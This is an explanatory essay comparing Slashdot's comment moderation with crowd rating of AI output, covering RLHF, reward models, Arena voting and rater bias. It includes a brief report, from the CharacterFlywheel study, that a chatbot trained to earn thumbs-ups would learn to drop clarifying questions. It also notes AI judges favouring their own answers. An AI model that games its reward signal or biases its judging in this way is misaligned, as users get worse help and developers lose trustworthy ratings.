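# Slashdot's comment moderation as a model for crowd-rating AI output, and how it fails

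## Slashdot's moderation and the rating of AI output

Slashdot is a website for technology news, especially about open-source software. Two friends, Rob Malda and Jeff Bates, started it in 1997. Its editors post short summaries of stories from elsewhere, and readers discuss each story in a comment thread. In 1999 the site gave readers the job of sorting those comments. Randomly chosen readers got a few points and could use each one to raise or lower a comment's score by one. Other readers later judged whether those votes were fair.

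A popular chatbot produces far more text than its makers could read, so they rely on ratings from users and paid workers to train the model and to check what it has already written. Slashdot's scheme is an old and well-documented attempt to get decent judgments from a large crowd of strangers, but which parts of it would work for rating AI output is an open question.

### From deleting comments to handing out votes

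Malda wrote the site's guidelines, *Slashdot Moderation* (1999), under his online name, CmdrTaco. He reported thousands of comments a day, with up to a thousand replies to a single story, and conceded that some were "down right terrible". On principle, the site also let anyone post without an account, under the label "Anonymous Coward", which made the comments harder to manage. Lampe and Resnick quote the reason in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, their 2004 study of the site's logs: some people have important information and are afraid to be linked to it.

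The other principle was that comments stayed up. Looking back in 2007, Malda wrote that Slashdot removed comments only in very rare legal cases, such as copyright demands or a visit from the Secret Service. A few readers once accused him of deleting comments after they noticed some disappearing. These were dummy comments that his bot posted under each new story, to spoil the popular game of racing to post first, and deleted as soon as a real comment arrived. He eventually switched the bot off.

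*The web as exception* (Stevenson, 2013) describes Slashdot's comments section in early 1998 as a plain chronological list with no user accounts, where anyone could sign a comment "Rob Malda", the name of the site's founder. Some users wrote scripts to flood it with junk. Malda could only remove offending comments by hand, and in January 1998 he warned readers that he might have to remove the whole feature. User accounts followed that summer, mostly in response to spam. They also let the site track what each user did, which the later moderation system depended on.

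In September 1998 Malda wrote code that gave comments a score, and he invited 25 regular contributors to add or subtract points. The code also kept a running total of the points each user's comments had earned. According to Stevenson, Malda had no particular reason for including this total, but in March 1999, when the original 25 moderators were tiring and the number of comments was still growing, he used the totals to pick 400 more. The total later became karma, the site's measure of a user's standing.

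The 400 moderators were hard to supervise. Malda reported on Slashdot on 25 March 1999 that he had thrown out about 15 of them within days for abuses and violations; the guidelines later put the number at several dozen. He also fixed the range of scores at −1 to 5, so that other moderators could easily restore a comment that someone had voted down unfairly. He cut each moderator's allowance from hundreds of points to dozens because he had concluded that the system had to limit each person's power to prevent one rogue from spoiling it for everyone.

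By September 1999 he had taken the last step and opened moderation to almost any regular reader, in short turns that Stevenson compares to jury duty. (Malda's 2007 account runs these stages together around the end of 1998. Stevenson's dates, which draw on posts from the time, are the safer ones.)

### Four goals and the finished scheme

The guidelines set four goals for moderation. It should "Promote Quality, Discourage Crap", keep the site easy to read for the widest possible audience, take up little of each moderator's time, and stop any one moderator from imposing a "reign of terror".

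Two of the four are about the moderators rather than the comments, and they explain much of what looks odd in the design. Giving each moderator only a few points keeps the work light and limits the damage any one of them can do. Malda made the points expire because he expected that people would otherwise save them for a story they had a strong opinion about, then use them to sway the discussion.

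In the finished scheme, the site occasionally gave a logged-in regular reader in good standing five moderation points, valid for three days. Each point moved one comment up or down by one, and the moderator had to choose a reason from a list, such as "Informative" or "Flamebait". Comments from logged-in users usually started at 1 and anonymous ones at 0. Nobody could both post and moderate in the same discussion. Readers picked a threshold and saw only the comments that scored at least that much, while a threshold of −1 showed everything. Metamoderation, added in September 1999, let users judge whether earlier moderations were fair. O'Reilly's *Comment Moderation*, a chapter from a book on the site's software, describes the intention as spreading power widely among users while letting it collect in the hands of those who use it well.

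Lampe and Resnick asked whether a system like Slashdot's could separate good comments from bad ones quickly and consistently, and their answer was "a qualified yes". By then the site drew about a third of a million people a day, and the median story attracted 257 comments. That is a decent record for volunteers with five votes each, so the scheme is worth examining.

### How human ratings train a model

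The standard method for training on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps, starting with a language model that has been trained on huge amounts of text and can only continue a passage. Lambert gave one such model the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and it supplied George W. Bush, then produced rambling text about the governor of Florida and an international convention on plant varieties.

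First, the developers train this model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it learns to reply. Second, people rate its replies, and the developers train a separate reward model to predict those ratings. Third, the language model writes many answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

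The ratings in the second step are usually comparisons: a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. If the reward model gives answer A the score *a* and answer B the score *b*, then the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

If two outputs have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to prefer either one. If one output leads by one point, about 73% of raters should prefer it, and with a two-point lead, about 88% should. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices raters made. Only the gap between two scores is meaningful, whereas a Slashdot score of 4 was supposed to mean the same thing under every story.

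Slashdot had no equivalent of a reward model, which can score an answer that no human has seen. A comment that no moderator rated kept its starting score. Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, suggested applying the reward-model idea to online discussions. A trusted moderator would judge a limited number of comments, and a machine-learning model would use those judgments and ordinary users' votes to predict what the moderator would decide about the rest.

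Clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer takes less effort than making a careful comparison. These ratings are plentiful but awkward to train on. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in commercial use, describes a model that predicts whether a user will press thumbs-up. In a small study, its scores agreed well with those of the ordinary reward model. The developers still decided against training directly on its predictions, partly because users often skip the button when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and press it only when the final answer arrives. A chatbot trained to earn thumbs-ups would therefore learn to stop asking such questions. The developers used the predictions only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

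*WildReward* (2026) learns from what users type next instead of from rating buttons. Its labelling rules generally treat "Okay, next question." as neutral and an enthusiastic follow-up that builds on the answer as positive.

Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. Other AI models now do a lot of the rating, and a program can often check answers in mathematics or code. But Lambert reports that the leading companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models. The people who rate output for a well-known chatbot are therefore often contracted workers rather than volunteers like Slashdot's moderators.

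### Training use and review use

The AI ratings described so far are all for training use, in which people collect ratings to change a model. In review use, people collect ratings to find, filter or rank existing outputs, and the model doesn't change.

Community Notes could use crowd ratings to review AI output. On the social network X, users write short notes that add context to posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes letting language models write notes as well. Their notes would join the same pool as everyone else's, and human raters alone would decide which to publish. A note would appear only if raters with differing perspectives found it helpful. The same ratings could also help train the models, since raters could explain what was wrong with a note and developers could use those explanations to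 improve the model that wrote it.

Public "arenas" are another kind of review, in which visitors vote on two anonymous answers shown side by side and the site uses the votes to rank the models. *SlopBench* (2026) runs one in which visitors pick the "sloppier" of two pieces of AI writing, or mark both. It had 1,587 accepted votes at the time of the paper, and in 378 of them the visitor marked both. The older votes don't record exactly which outputs the visitor saw, so they can still help to rank models but can't be used to find the bad outputs. Slashdot kept each vote attached to its comment, and a crowd that is supposed to catch particular failures would likewise need each vote attached to the outputs it judged.

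### Where the two cases come apart

A Slashdot comment sat in a public thread that thousands of people might read. If one moderator marked it down unfairly, another could mark it back up. Most chatbot answers have only one reader, the person who asked, so nobody else can correct a careless thumbs-down unless the company shows the private conversation to strangers.

Companies can get second opinions by paying several people to rate the same answers, but those raters are not the people who needed the answers. Lambert lists as an open question whether preferences people express as part of a job carry over to the eventual users.

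Slashdot could start a comment at a higher score if its author had a record of writing good ones. But when one model has written every answer in the pool, the author's record is the same for all of them, so it cannot help a reviewer decide which to distrust.

The bigger difference is that a Slashdot vote changed only what the site displayed, while a training vote changes the model that writes the answers. At worst, a Slashdot vote dropped a good comment below some readers' thresholds, and they could still find it by lowering them. A training vote affects the reward model, then the language model, and then the answers given to people who never saw the rated output and have no threshold to lower. It is also hard to reverse once training is over, whereas the next Slashdot moderator could cancel a vote with a click.

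This matters particularly for Malda's second goal, stated in his March 1999 post, of pleasing both the reader with time for ten good comments and the reader who enjoyed wading through a thousand bad-tempered ones. Thresholds let him serve both. Using a conventional reward model in effect forces a choice between them, because it reduces raters' disagreements to one number and everybody then gets the same resulting model. Lambert also leaves open whether to treat disagreement among raters as noise or as information.

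Slashdot's votes affected writers too, so the contrast is a matter of degree. Stevenson quotes a commenter from the first days of the 400 moderators who wondered whether knowing about them was changing what he wrote, and who asked if anyone had read Foucault, the philosopher who wrote about surveillance. But unlike a training algorithm, which applies whatever score it gets, a human commenter could ignore a low one.

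Review use is much closer to Slashdot's moderation, because a vote decides what people see and a later vote can reverse it. Most chatbots lack a shared thread, however, so somebody has to assemble a pool of outputs that many people are allowed to read.

### What people have tried

Nobody seems to have applied Slashdot's whole moderation scheme to AI output, or to have published a detailed proposal for doing so. The comparison is mainly an analogy, and the evidence for it comes from projects that share a feature or two with Slashdot.

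The closest parallel to Slashdot's moderation is OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to collect training data for an open chatbot. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages, along with 461,292 quality ratings. Volunteers could choose their tasks or let the site draw one at random, weighted towards what the project needed. They earned points in a system quite like Slashdot's karma. Many of the points arrived only after other users had ranked their work highly, and they could lose points if others agreed in voting it down. A "Trollboard" listed the users with the most reports and negative labels, to show the few human moderators where to look.

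OpenAssistant gave volunteers points as a reward for work, whereas Slashdot gave moderators a limited number of points to spend on rating comments. OpenAssistant's volunteers could also attach quality labels to any message, as often as they liked. People wrote roughly 95% of the messages, including most of the assistant's replies, so the crowd was largely rating humans who were playing the part of an AI.

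Researchers have also used forum votes in training. In *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024) trained GPT Neo 125M, a very small language model, with scores from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as the human feedback. Users had scored one another's posts, which sorted answers for other programmers to read. That was review use, and the researchers later put the same scores to training use.

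## Who gets to rate

Many Slashdot readers wanted everyone to be able to moderate, but Malda thought the potential for abuse was too great. He called choosing moderators probably the most difficult part of the process. He had the software screen out unsuitable users and pick moderators from the rest.

### Five tests and a lottery

In his guidelines, CmdrTaco set five conditions for becoming a moderator:

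- Moderators had to be logged in, because the software could not hold anonymous visitors to account.
- They had to read the site about as often as the average user, and visits to the homepage didn't count. Malda wanted people from "the middle of the pack", which left out both compulsive reloaders and anyone who had just happened to read an article that week.
- Their accounts could not be among the newest few thousand. This stopped people from opening accounts just to get votes, and it gave newcomers a few weeks to learn how the site worked.
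- They had to be willing. Anyone could opt out in their user preferences.
- Their karma could not be negative, a rule meant to weed out spam accounts.

The karma test was easier to pass than it sounds. Malda wrote that non-negative karma meant a user had posted more good comments than bad. But *Slash Moderation* (CmdrTaco, 1999), a copy of the rules for other sites running the same software, defined karma as the sum of all moderation done to a user and started everyone at 0, so a user who had never written a comment passed. Lampe and Resnick wrote that moderators needed "high karma", which may describe a later rule or just be loose wording.

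Users who passed the tests entered a pool of eligible moderators. Every 30 minutes, the software counted the new comments and gave tokens to a proportionate number of users in the pool. A user who had collected enough tokens became a moderator and received five points. The user returned to the pool after spending the points or after three days, whichever came first. Tokens built up over many rounds, so a user had to stay eligible for a while to get a turn.

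Malda didn't explain how the software chose who got tokens each round, but to users it looked like a lottery. Slashdot's help page, *Moderation and Metamoderation*, says, "You never know when you'll be selected".

Malda thought three days still gave moderators too much time to save their points for a favourite argument, and he considered cutting the limit to 24 hours from when a user learned of the points. Expired points would go to someone else. He was probably right to worry, because Slashdot's editors posted about two dozen stories a day in 2003, which let a moderator choose among some seventy new stories in three days. The limit made it harder to wait for a particular argument, but a moderator with several pet subjects would often find one of them before the points expired.

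Malda kept the ban on posting and moderating in the same discussion, although he said it was one of the more controversial parts of the system. Most obviously, the ban prevents users from marking down the people they are arguing with. He also refused to refund points to moderators who later posted in a discussion they had moderated. In his example, a moderator called Bob moderates a discussion, waits a day until it has gone quiet, posts a comment there, takes his points back and starts again elsewhere. Refunds would let Bob remain a moderator for as long as he liked.

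The ban on moderating and commenting in the same discussion can exclude knowledgeable moderators, because the people who know most about a subject often want to comment on it. Malda replied that enough "lurkers", people who read without posting, were moderating.

### Who moderated in 2003

Lampe and Resnick studied 293,608 moderations on Slashdot from 31 May to 30 July 2003 and counted 24,069 people who had moderated at least once. Nearly 8,000 of them (32%) posted no comments in those two months. Of the users who did comment, 41% also moderated.

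The median moderator cast 7 votes, between one and two turns' worth of points. Apart from paid staff, nobody cast more than 164, or about one in every 1,800 votes. A single account could not do much damage at that rate, though a person with several accounts could do more.

Still, 164 is surprisingly high for a lottery. At five points a turn, it takes at least 33 turns in 61 days, so this user was getting points roughly every other day. Metamoderation may be one reason, since the site used it partly to reward good moderators with more points. Turns were not spread evenly among the people who took part.

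The site's paid editors had unlimited moderation points, and some users objected to how the editors used them. Editors made only 2.4% of the moderations in the logs, or about 7,000. Ordinary users did nearly all the moderating, although even a few votes can greatly affect the comments that receive them.

### Buttons and open arenas

The easiest way to recruit people to rate AI output is to put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every answer. This method keeps at most one of Slashdot's rules, the login requirement. Any user can rate from the first day, without being chosen by lottery or having to ration votes. Users decide whether to rate and which answers to rate, so ratings exist only where somebody cared enough to click. The unrated answers are therefore not a random sample. For example, users of the *CharacterFlywheel* models often left clarifying questions unrated.

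The buttons also reverse Slashdot's ban on moderating a discussion you took part in, since only the user in the conversation can press them. This often helps, because the person who asked knows what the answer was for. It is a problem when the user is arguing with the chatbot and wants to win, which is close to what the ban was meant to prevent.

Public comparison sites let any visitor vote. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which started as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in mid-2026 that it had more than 10 million monthly visitors, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, though some conversations took place in modes without voting.

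In an Arena "battle", a visitor types a prompt and reads answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation, then vote for one answer, call it a tie, or mark both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only afterwards. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that voting is optional. The votes are mainly used to rank models, but the company says in Arena's *How It Works* that it also shares some feedback with developers to help them improve their models.

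Arena has almost none of Slashdot's entry rules. According to Arena's *FAQ*, anyone can vote as many times as they like. People can use the site without logging in, though some features, such as choosing the two models, require an account (Arena, 2026). Arena's rate limits (2026) restrict how often a visitor can chat, which indirectly limits votes. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) reported a daily cap on votes from each network address but found no user verification and no checks that voters were paying attention.

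Arena does control what each visitor judges. The sampling policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives most public models a roughly equal chance of appearing and shows some new or leading ones more often. Votes count towards the ranking only if the visitor cast them before seeing the models' names. A fan of one company's model therefore can't simply select it and vote for it, whereas a Slashdot moderator could go straight to a friend's comment.

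Without a firm limit on votes per person, a few people can do much of the voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 from 491,867 network addresses, an average of fewer than four votes per address. But on the pairs of models that never changed, which made up most of the data, 22% of the votes came from the busiest 1% of addresses.

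On Slashdot, the busiest 1% of moderators cast less than about 13% of the votes, the share they would have had if each had reached the maximum of 164. The comparison is rough, since Arena's data cover fifteen months and Slashdot's cover two, and a network address is not always one person. Heavy voters are also not necessarily bad ones. Chen and colleagues got nearly the same main result, about how voters' standards change over time, when they left out the busiest 1%.

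### Arenas that know more about their voters

Smaller arenas have similar trouble with self-selection. One example is the French government's arena for collecting ratings in French. *compar:IA* (2026), the paper describing it, acknowledges that participants tend to be interested in AI or digital tools already, and that promoting the site through educational and institutional networks reinforces this. The paper also warns that visitors may write short, simplified prompts to test the models instead of bringing real tasks, which would make the prompts unrepresentative as well as the voters.

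Registration reveals such a skew but doesn't remove it. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a volunteer arena for Basque that attracted about 1,680 people in 14 days and required them to state their education and their command of the language. Most had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke Basque natively or at a high level. Fluent speakers are the right people to judge whether a model writes good Basque, but graduates may prefer different answers from other Basque speakers.

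TTS Arena, where visitors compare computer-generated voices, comes closest to Slashdot's entry rules. According to TTS Arena's *Voting*, voters must log in with an account on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the account must be at least 30 days old. They must also listen to enough of each clip before voting. Visitors can type their own line for the voices to read, but a vote affects the public ranking only if the line came unchanged from the site's random pool. Anyone who qualifies can vote at any time, without Slashdot's lottery or expiring points.

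### Volunteers and paid workers

OpenAssistant accepted volunteers in 2023 without a lottery or a karma test. Many came from the English-speaking open-source machine-learning community, and Kilcher and colleagues attributed the large amount of Spanish material to publicity from prominent machine-learning figures in Spain. They surveyed contributors through the project's chat server. Of the 270 who answered, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. The survey probably reached the most active contributors, so the full group may have been more varied.

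The project divided the work into small tasks. It sought three people to check each reply for spam, rule-breaking and poor quality, then asked volunteers to rank competing replies until each had appeared in three rankings. It limited how many unfinished tasks one person could hold at a time but had no equivalent of Slashdot's five-vote allowance, and a small number of "power users" supplied a significant share of the data. Kilcher and colleagues thought this had probably given those users' values and interests too much weight.

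The site used a lottery to choose prompts rather than raters, because writing prompts was so popular that only some could grow into full conversations. The same volunteers could also write replies and rank other people's. Slashdot also let its users write and rate comments, but never in the same discussion.

Paid workers usually face stricter entry requirements than volunteers. *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024), a study of how people judge a search assistant's answers and explanations, accepted only workers in the United States with more than 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 97%. The approval rate serves the same purpose as karma on Slashdot, and the number of tasks serves the same purpose as account age.

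Even so, the researchers threw out 113 of the 273 submissions, or 41%, because the workers failed at least four of ten attention checks. This is only one study, but it suggests that a good record is a weak guarantee of careful work. Slashdot's karma test was much easier to pass, and it measured whether people wrote good comments, which is a different skill from judging them.

Employers can also choose raters to represent a population. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, with quotas for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns and then compared them. The researchers weighted the results to match census data.

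They found that age mattered most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came second among British 18- to 34-year-olds and tenth among those over 55. All three authors work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has an interest in showing that recruitment matters, but the gaps are large enough to take seriously. An arena whose raters are mostly young enthusiasts could easily rank a different model first than a broader group would.

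Without such quotas, a paid workforce can be as lopsided as a volunteer one. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on an early chatbot, acknowledges that its paid raters might not fully reflect the chatbot's users, and that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented.

### What random selection buys

None of these projects draws its raters by lot, so the case for doing it rests mostly on Slashdot. The clearest benefit is that a Slashdot reader angered by a story could moderate its comments only if they already had points or happened to get some soon. A chatbot user or an Arena visitor can start voting as soon as they feel strongly. We can't tell from the logs how much fairer this made Slashdot's votes, because Slashdot had no self-appointed moderators to compare with.

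The scheme also spread the work over many people, mostly because of the five-point allowance. A rota, or a flat limit of five votes a week, would have done the same. A lottery also stops people from planning around it, which matters mainly against organised cheating.

A fair draw from Slashdot's eligible users represented only those users, not all readers, because the site had already excluded newcomers, occasional visitors, the heaviest readers and everyone who read without logging in. Past moderators also influenced who was eligible, since their votes fed into karma, and this may have helped to preserve a shared taste. After the draw, people who had no interest in moderating could let their points expire, so the active moderators were also self-selected.

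If a chatbot company copied these tests, it would exclude from rating anyone who tried the product, disliked it and left, because they would never become regular users with established accounts. The company would have to rely on satisfied customers to identify the product's faults.

Seniority rules can change the verdicts too. Chen and colleagues found that Arena voters with at least ten earlier votes marked both answers as bad 2.56 percentage points more often than less experienced voters did in the same month, against an average of about 17%. Practice may make people stricter, or strict people may stay longer. Either way, excluding newcomers would probably make the crowd harsher as well as better informed.

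A bigger weakness is that Slashdot drew moderators at random but let them choose which comments to rate. Lampe and Resnick point out that moderators read as they normally would and voted only on comments whose scores they thought should change. This kept the work light, but comments in less visible places got less attention. Arena instead lets voters select themselves and controls which models they see.

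It would make sense for a company reviewing AI output to draw raters from its users and give each of them a few randomly chosen outputs, with permission from the people whose conversations they came from. Slashdot had good reason not to assign comments, since doing so would have interrupted people who had come to read a discussion. That concern doesn't apply to people who have agreed to check a batch of chatbot answers.

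Assigning answers to raters creates a new problem because people will get answers they are not competent to judge. OpenAssistant's guidelines told volunteers to skip a reply if they couldn't determine whether it was valid. That is sensible, but it brings back some self-selection, because the hardest answers then go to whoever feels most confident.

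## How votes become a score

A Slashdot comment began with a score between −1 and 2, and each vote raised or lowered that score by one. The software ignored any vote that would have taken the score below −1 or above 5. These scores worked well enough for sorting comments on a page, but they make poor labels for training a model because they depend on who wrote the comment and the order in which the votes arrived, as well as on what the voters thought.

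### Where a comment started

A comment's starting score depended on its author's karma. In Debian's *comments.pl*, an archived copy of the code that handled comments in 2002, a logged-in user's comment normally started at 1. The code subtracted one point for negative karma or two for very low karma, and added one for high karma unless the user declined the bonus. According to O'Reilly's *Moderation Configuration Variables*, the default cut-offs were −10 for very low karma and 25 for high karma, on a scale from −25 to 50.

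A comment that started at 1 needed three more upvotes than downvotes to reach 4. An anonymous comment started at 0, so it needed four more, and a comment by a user with high karma started at 2, so it needed two more. The percentages below come from Lampe and Resnick's logs of nearly 490,000 comments in 2003.

| Starting score | Net upvotes needed to reach 4 | Finished where they started | Finished at 4 or 5 |
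|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 4 | 76.3% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 3 | 72.6% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 71.0% | 15.7% |

### Why the order of votes matters

If a comment at 5 gets an upvote and then a downvote, the upvote has no effect and the comment ends at 4. If the downvote comes first, the comment drops to 4 and the upvote brings it back to 5.

More votes can widen the gap between the final scores that different voting orders produce. Suppose a comment starts at 1 and gets six upvotes followed by two downvotes. It reaches the maximum of 5 after four upvotes, so the last two have no effect, and the downvotes then lower it to 3. If the two downvotes come first, it falls to −1 and then climbs to 5.

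In the 2002 code, an ignored vote used none of the moderator's points and left the author's karma unchanged, but the software still logged it so that metamoderators could judge it. The software also cancelled a moderator's votes in a discussion if the moderator later posted there. A bug fix on SourceForge, a code-sharing site, describes comments ending up with scores outside the permitted range because the software reversed votes without checking the limits. For example, Ann lowers a comment from 5 to 4, and Carl raises it back to 5. Ann then posts in the discussion, so the software reverses her downvote and the comment's score rises to 6.

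Enforcing the limits doesn't completely solve the problem. If Ann raises a comment from 4 to the maximum of 5, the software ignores Carl's later upvote. Cancelling Ann's vote then returns the comment to 4, although Carl's vote would have raised it to 5 if Ann had never voted. A company trying to remove a bad rater's influence from a capped score would have the same problem, unless it had kept every vote and could recalculate the score.

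### Many reasons, one number

Slashdot's help page defines the reasons moderators had to choose from. An "Insightful" comment makes the reader think, an "Informative" one adds new facts, and a "Funny" one should be funny, not just try to be. Among the negative reasons, "Flamebait" is written to insult and enrage, while a "Troll" is a slyer comment meant to provoke indignant replies.

Every positive reason added one point and every negative reason took one away, so a good joke could score as high as a careful correction. The help page tells metamoderators not to worry if a moderator chose "Insightful" where they would have chosen "Informative", because both are worth +1.

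Slashdot's software kept one adjective with each comment's score, and in the 2002 code each new adjective replaced the previous one. If four moderators rate a comment "Insightful", raising it from 1 to 5, and a fifth then rates it "Troll", the comment has a score of 4 and the label "Troll".

"Overrated" and "Underrated" changed a comment's score but not its label. Slashdot's example of an overrated comment is a knock-knock joke with a score of 5. Several moderators probably saw it at nearly the same time and each gave it a point, which raised it higher than it deserved. A moderator who votes "Overrated" is therefore judging the score more than the comment, and could enjoy the joke and still vote it down.

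Readers could recover a little of the lost information. Slashdot's *Karma, Thresholds, Abuse, etc* explains that users could set their own bonuses and penalties, such as raising the scores of "Insightful" comments or lowering those of anonymous ones. A reader who wanted facts could presumably lower the scores of jokes the same way. A model trained on the total score has no such setting, and a developer who wanted more informative answers from it might get more jokes.

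### How much was settled before anyone voted

In Lampe and Resnick's data, the correlation between starting and final scores was 0.69, so the starting score alone accounts for about 48% (0.69 squared) of the variation in final scores.

In a regression that held the author's karma, the comment's length and its place in the discussion constant, each extra point in a comment's starting score was associated with 1.08 extra points in its final score. The starting score and these other factors together accounted for only 52% of the variation in final scores, and the other factors added little to what the starting score already predicted.

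These figures are less damning than they sound, because the final score includes the starting score. If nobody had voted, the coefficient would have been 1 and the correlation perfect. Most comments received no votes, so their starting and final scores were identical, which accounts for much of the result.

Votes raised comments that started at 2 by about 0.5 points on average, those that started at 1 by about 0.4, and those that started at 0 by less than 0.1. These averages come from comparing the starting and final scores in Lampe and Resnick's table. If anything, voters slightly widened the head start that reputation gave.

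This may have been fair, since users with high karma had mostly earned it by writing good comments and probably kept writing them. The logs can't show whether moderators were responding to the comment or to its author's name.

Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues (2023), in *Identity effects in social media*, ran an experiment on a news site where users vote on comments. They randomly hid the commenter's name from some viewers and showed it to others. According to an MIT Sloan press release (2022), the experiment ran for 89 weeks, with more than 6,400 viewers and nearly 350,000 comments. People voted faster when they could see the name. Well-regarded commenters got more upvotes when their names were shown, and badly regarded commenters got fewer upvotes and more downvotes.

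Taylor and colleagues estimated that names accounted for 28% to 61% of the variation in voting associated with an author's reputation, past output and exchange of votes with the viewer. (The press release turns this into more than half of *all* the variation in voting, which is a much bigger claim.)

If Slashdot's moderators behaved like these viewers, reputation affected a comment's score twice, first through its starting points and again through moderators who could see who wrote it. A reward model trained on such scores could learn to favour the style of high-karma users, even when a comment was wrong.

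### Hiding the author

A rater who knows which model wrote an answer may do the same thing. The evidence on human raters is mixed, and most of it compares AI labels with human ones. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people found identical arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI instead of a human. But in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an AI label barely changed how people rated a chatbot. The results ruled out any effect larger than about 5 points on a 100-point scale on how warm the chatbot seemed, even though 97.8% of those who saw the label remembered it.

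AI judges can be far more sensitive to names. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false labels shifted the judges' preference scores by up to 50 percentage points. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of who wrote the text. Those models are now old, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports that the displayed label changed the scores of identical research proposals, while the real author made no significant difference.

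The usual remedy is a blind comparison, as in Arena's battles, with the software deciding at random which answer goes where.

Placing the answers in random order also matters. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), paid raters compared pairs of answers and preferred the second in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They may have leaned towards whichever answer they read last, or the stronger models may have appeared second more often. Showing each model equally often in each position removes the latter possibility and stops any lean towards the last answer from favouring either model.

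Blind tests are also a good way to check a loud complaint. When many ChatGPT users objected to GPT-5 in 2025, an anonymous developer built a website that showed pairs of unlabelled answers, one from GPT-5 and one from the older GPT-4o. Visitors voted for several rounds before learning which model they had favoured, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*.

Raters can favour a model's style even when its name is hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges ranking medical answers still favoured their own when they couldn't see who had written them. Revealing the names reduced this preference slightly, by about a tenth of a place in the ranking. Most of the bias therefore seems to come from something in the text, such as its formatting or way of reasoning. People who use one chatbot every day can probably recognise its style too, so hiding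 the name doesn't make their votes completely blind.

### What a missing vote means

Slashdot's moderators voted only to change a score, so the log looks the same whether an unrated comment already had the right score or nobody with moderation points had read it.

The current score makes the silence even harder to interpret. A moderator who thinks a comment deserves a 2 will leave it alone if it has a 2, raise it if it has a 0, and perhaps lower it if it has a 4. One moderator who posted a patch on SourceForge said he set his threshold at 1 or 2 and paid most attention to comments with those scores. He guessed that this was common, and he wanted a way to hide higher-scoring comments. His silence about a comment at 0 means he never saw it, and he may have just scrolled past a comment at 5.

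Lampe and Resnick suggested a special view for moderators that would flag comments still needing attention. Once enough moderators had seen a flagged comment and left it alone, the software would treat its score as correct. This requires a record of what each moderator saw, which their logs didn't contain.

A chatbot company knows which answers it displayed, but a user who reads an answer without rating it may have given up and gone elsewhere rather than approved of it. If the company counted every unrated answer as a success, it would also reward answers that made people leave.

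It is better to let raters say that they looked and have no preference. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) did this when testing a new method for deciding how AI companions should use what they remember about a user. One AI judge, GPT-6 Pro, preferred the new method in 36.5% of pairs and the old one in 21.3%, and chose "cannot distinguish" in the other 42.3%. Leaving out those undecided pairs would hide how often the judge saw no difference and make the new method appear to win 63% of the time.

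Wang and colleagues, by contrast, didn't allow ties, because they wanted raters to look harder for small differences. Raters could still skip a task or mark both answers as invalid. Forcing a choice gets more information from careful raters, but careless ones may guess.

### Training on totals

The simplest way to train a reward model on a net score is regression, in which the model predicts the score and training reduces the squared error. Wang and colleagues did this with helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4.

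A developer could do the same with Slashdot's scores, but a comment's score doesn't show which votes produced it. A comment with a score of 1 may have had no votes, or five upvotes and five downvotes. In Lampe and Resnick's data, 15% of the comments that received any votes had both upvotes and downvotes. A score of 3 could mean three upvotes for an anonymous writer or one for a user with high karma. A comment with a score of 5 may have just reached that score or may have received dozens of upvotes.

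### Training on pairs

Pairwise choices avoid most of this, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two answers' scores. Suppose 75 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. The model then puts A's score above B's by the natural logarithm of 75/25, or about 1.1. If 75 of 100 other raters prefer B to a third answer, C, then B is also 1.1 above C. That puts A 2.2 above C, so the model predicts that 90% of raters would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them.

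No answer starts with a bonus, and the order of the votes doesn't matter if the developer fits the scores to all the votes at once. Order does matter in rankings that use Elo, a system from chess that updates the ratings after each comparison. *HAL* (2026), which used human votes to test whether training had made chatbots sound more human, dealt with this by shuffling the comparisons 500 times and averaging the ratings.

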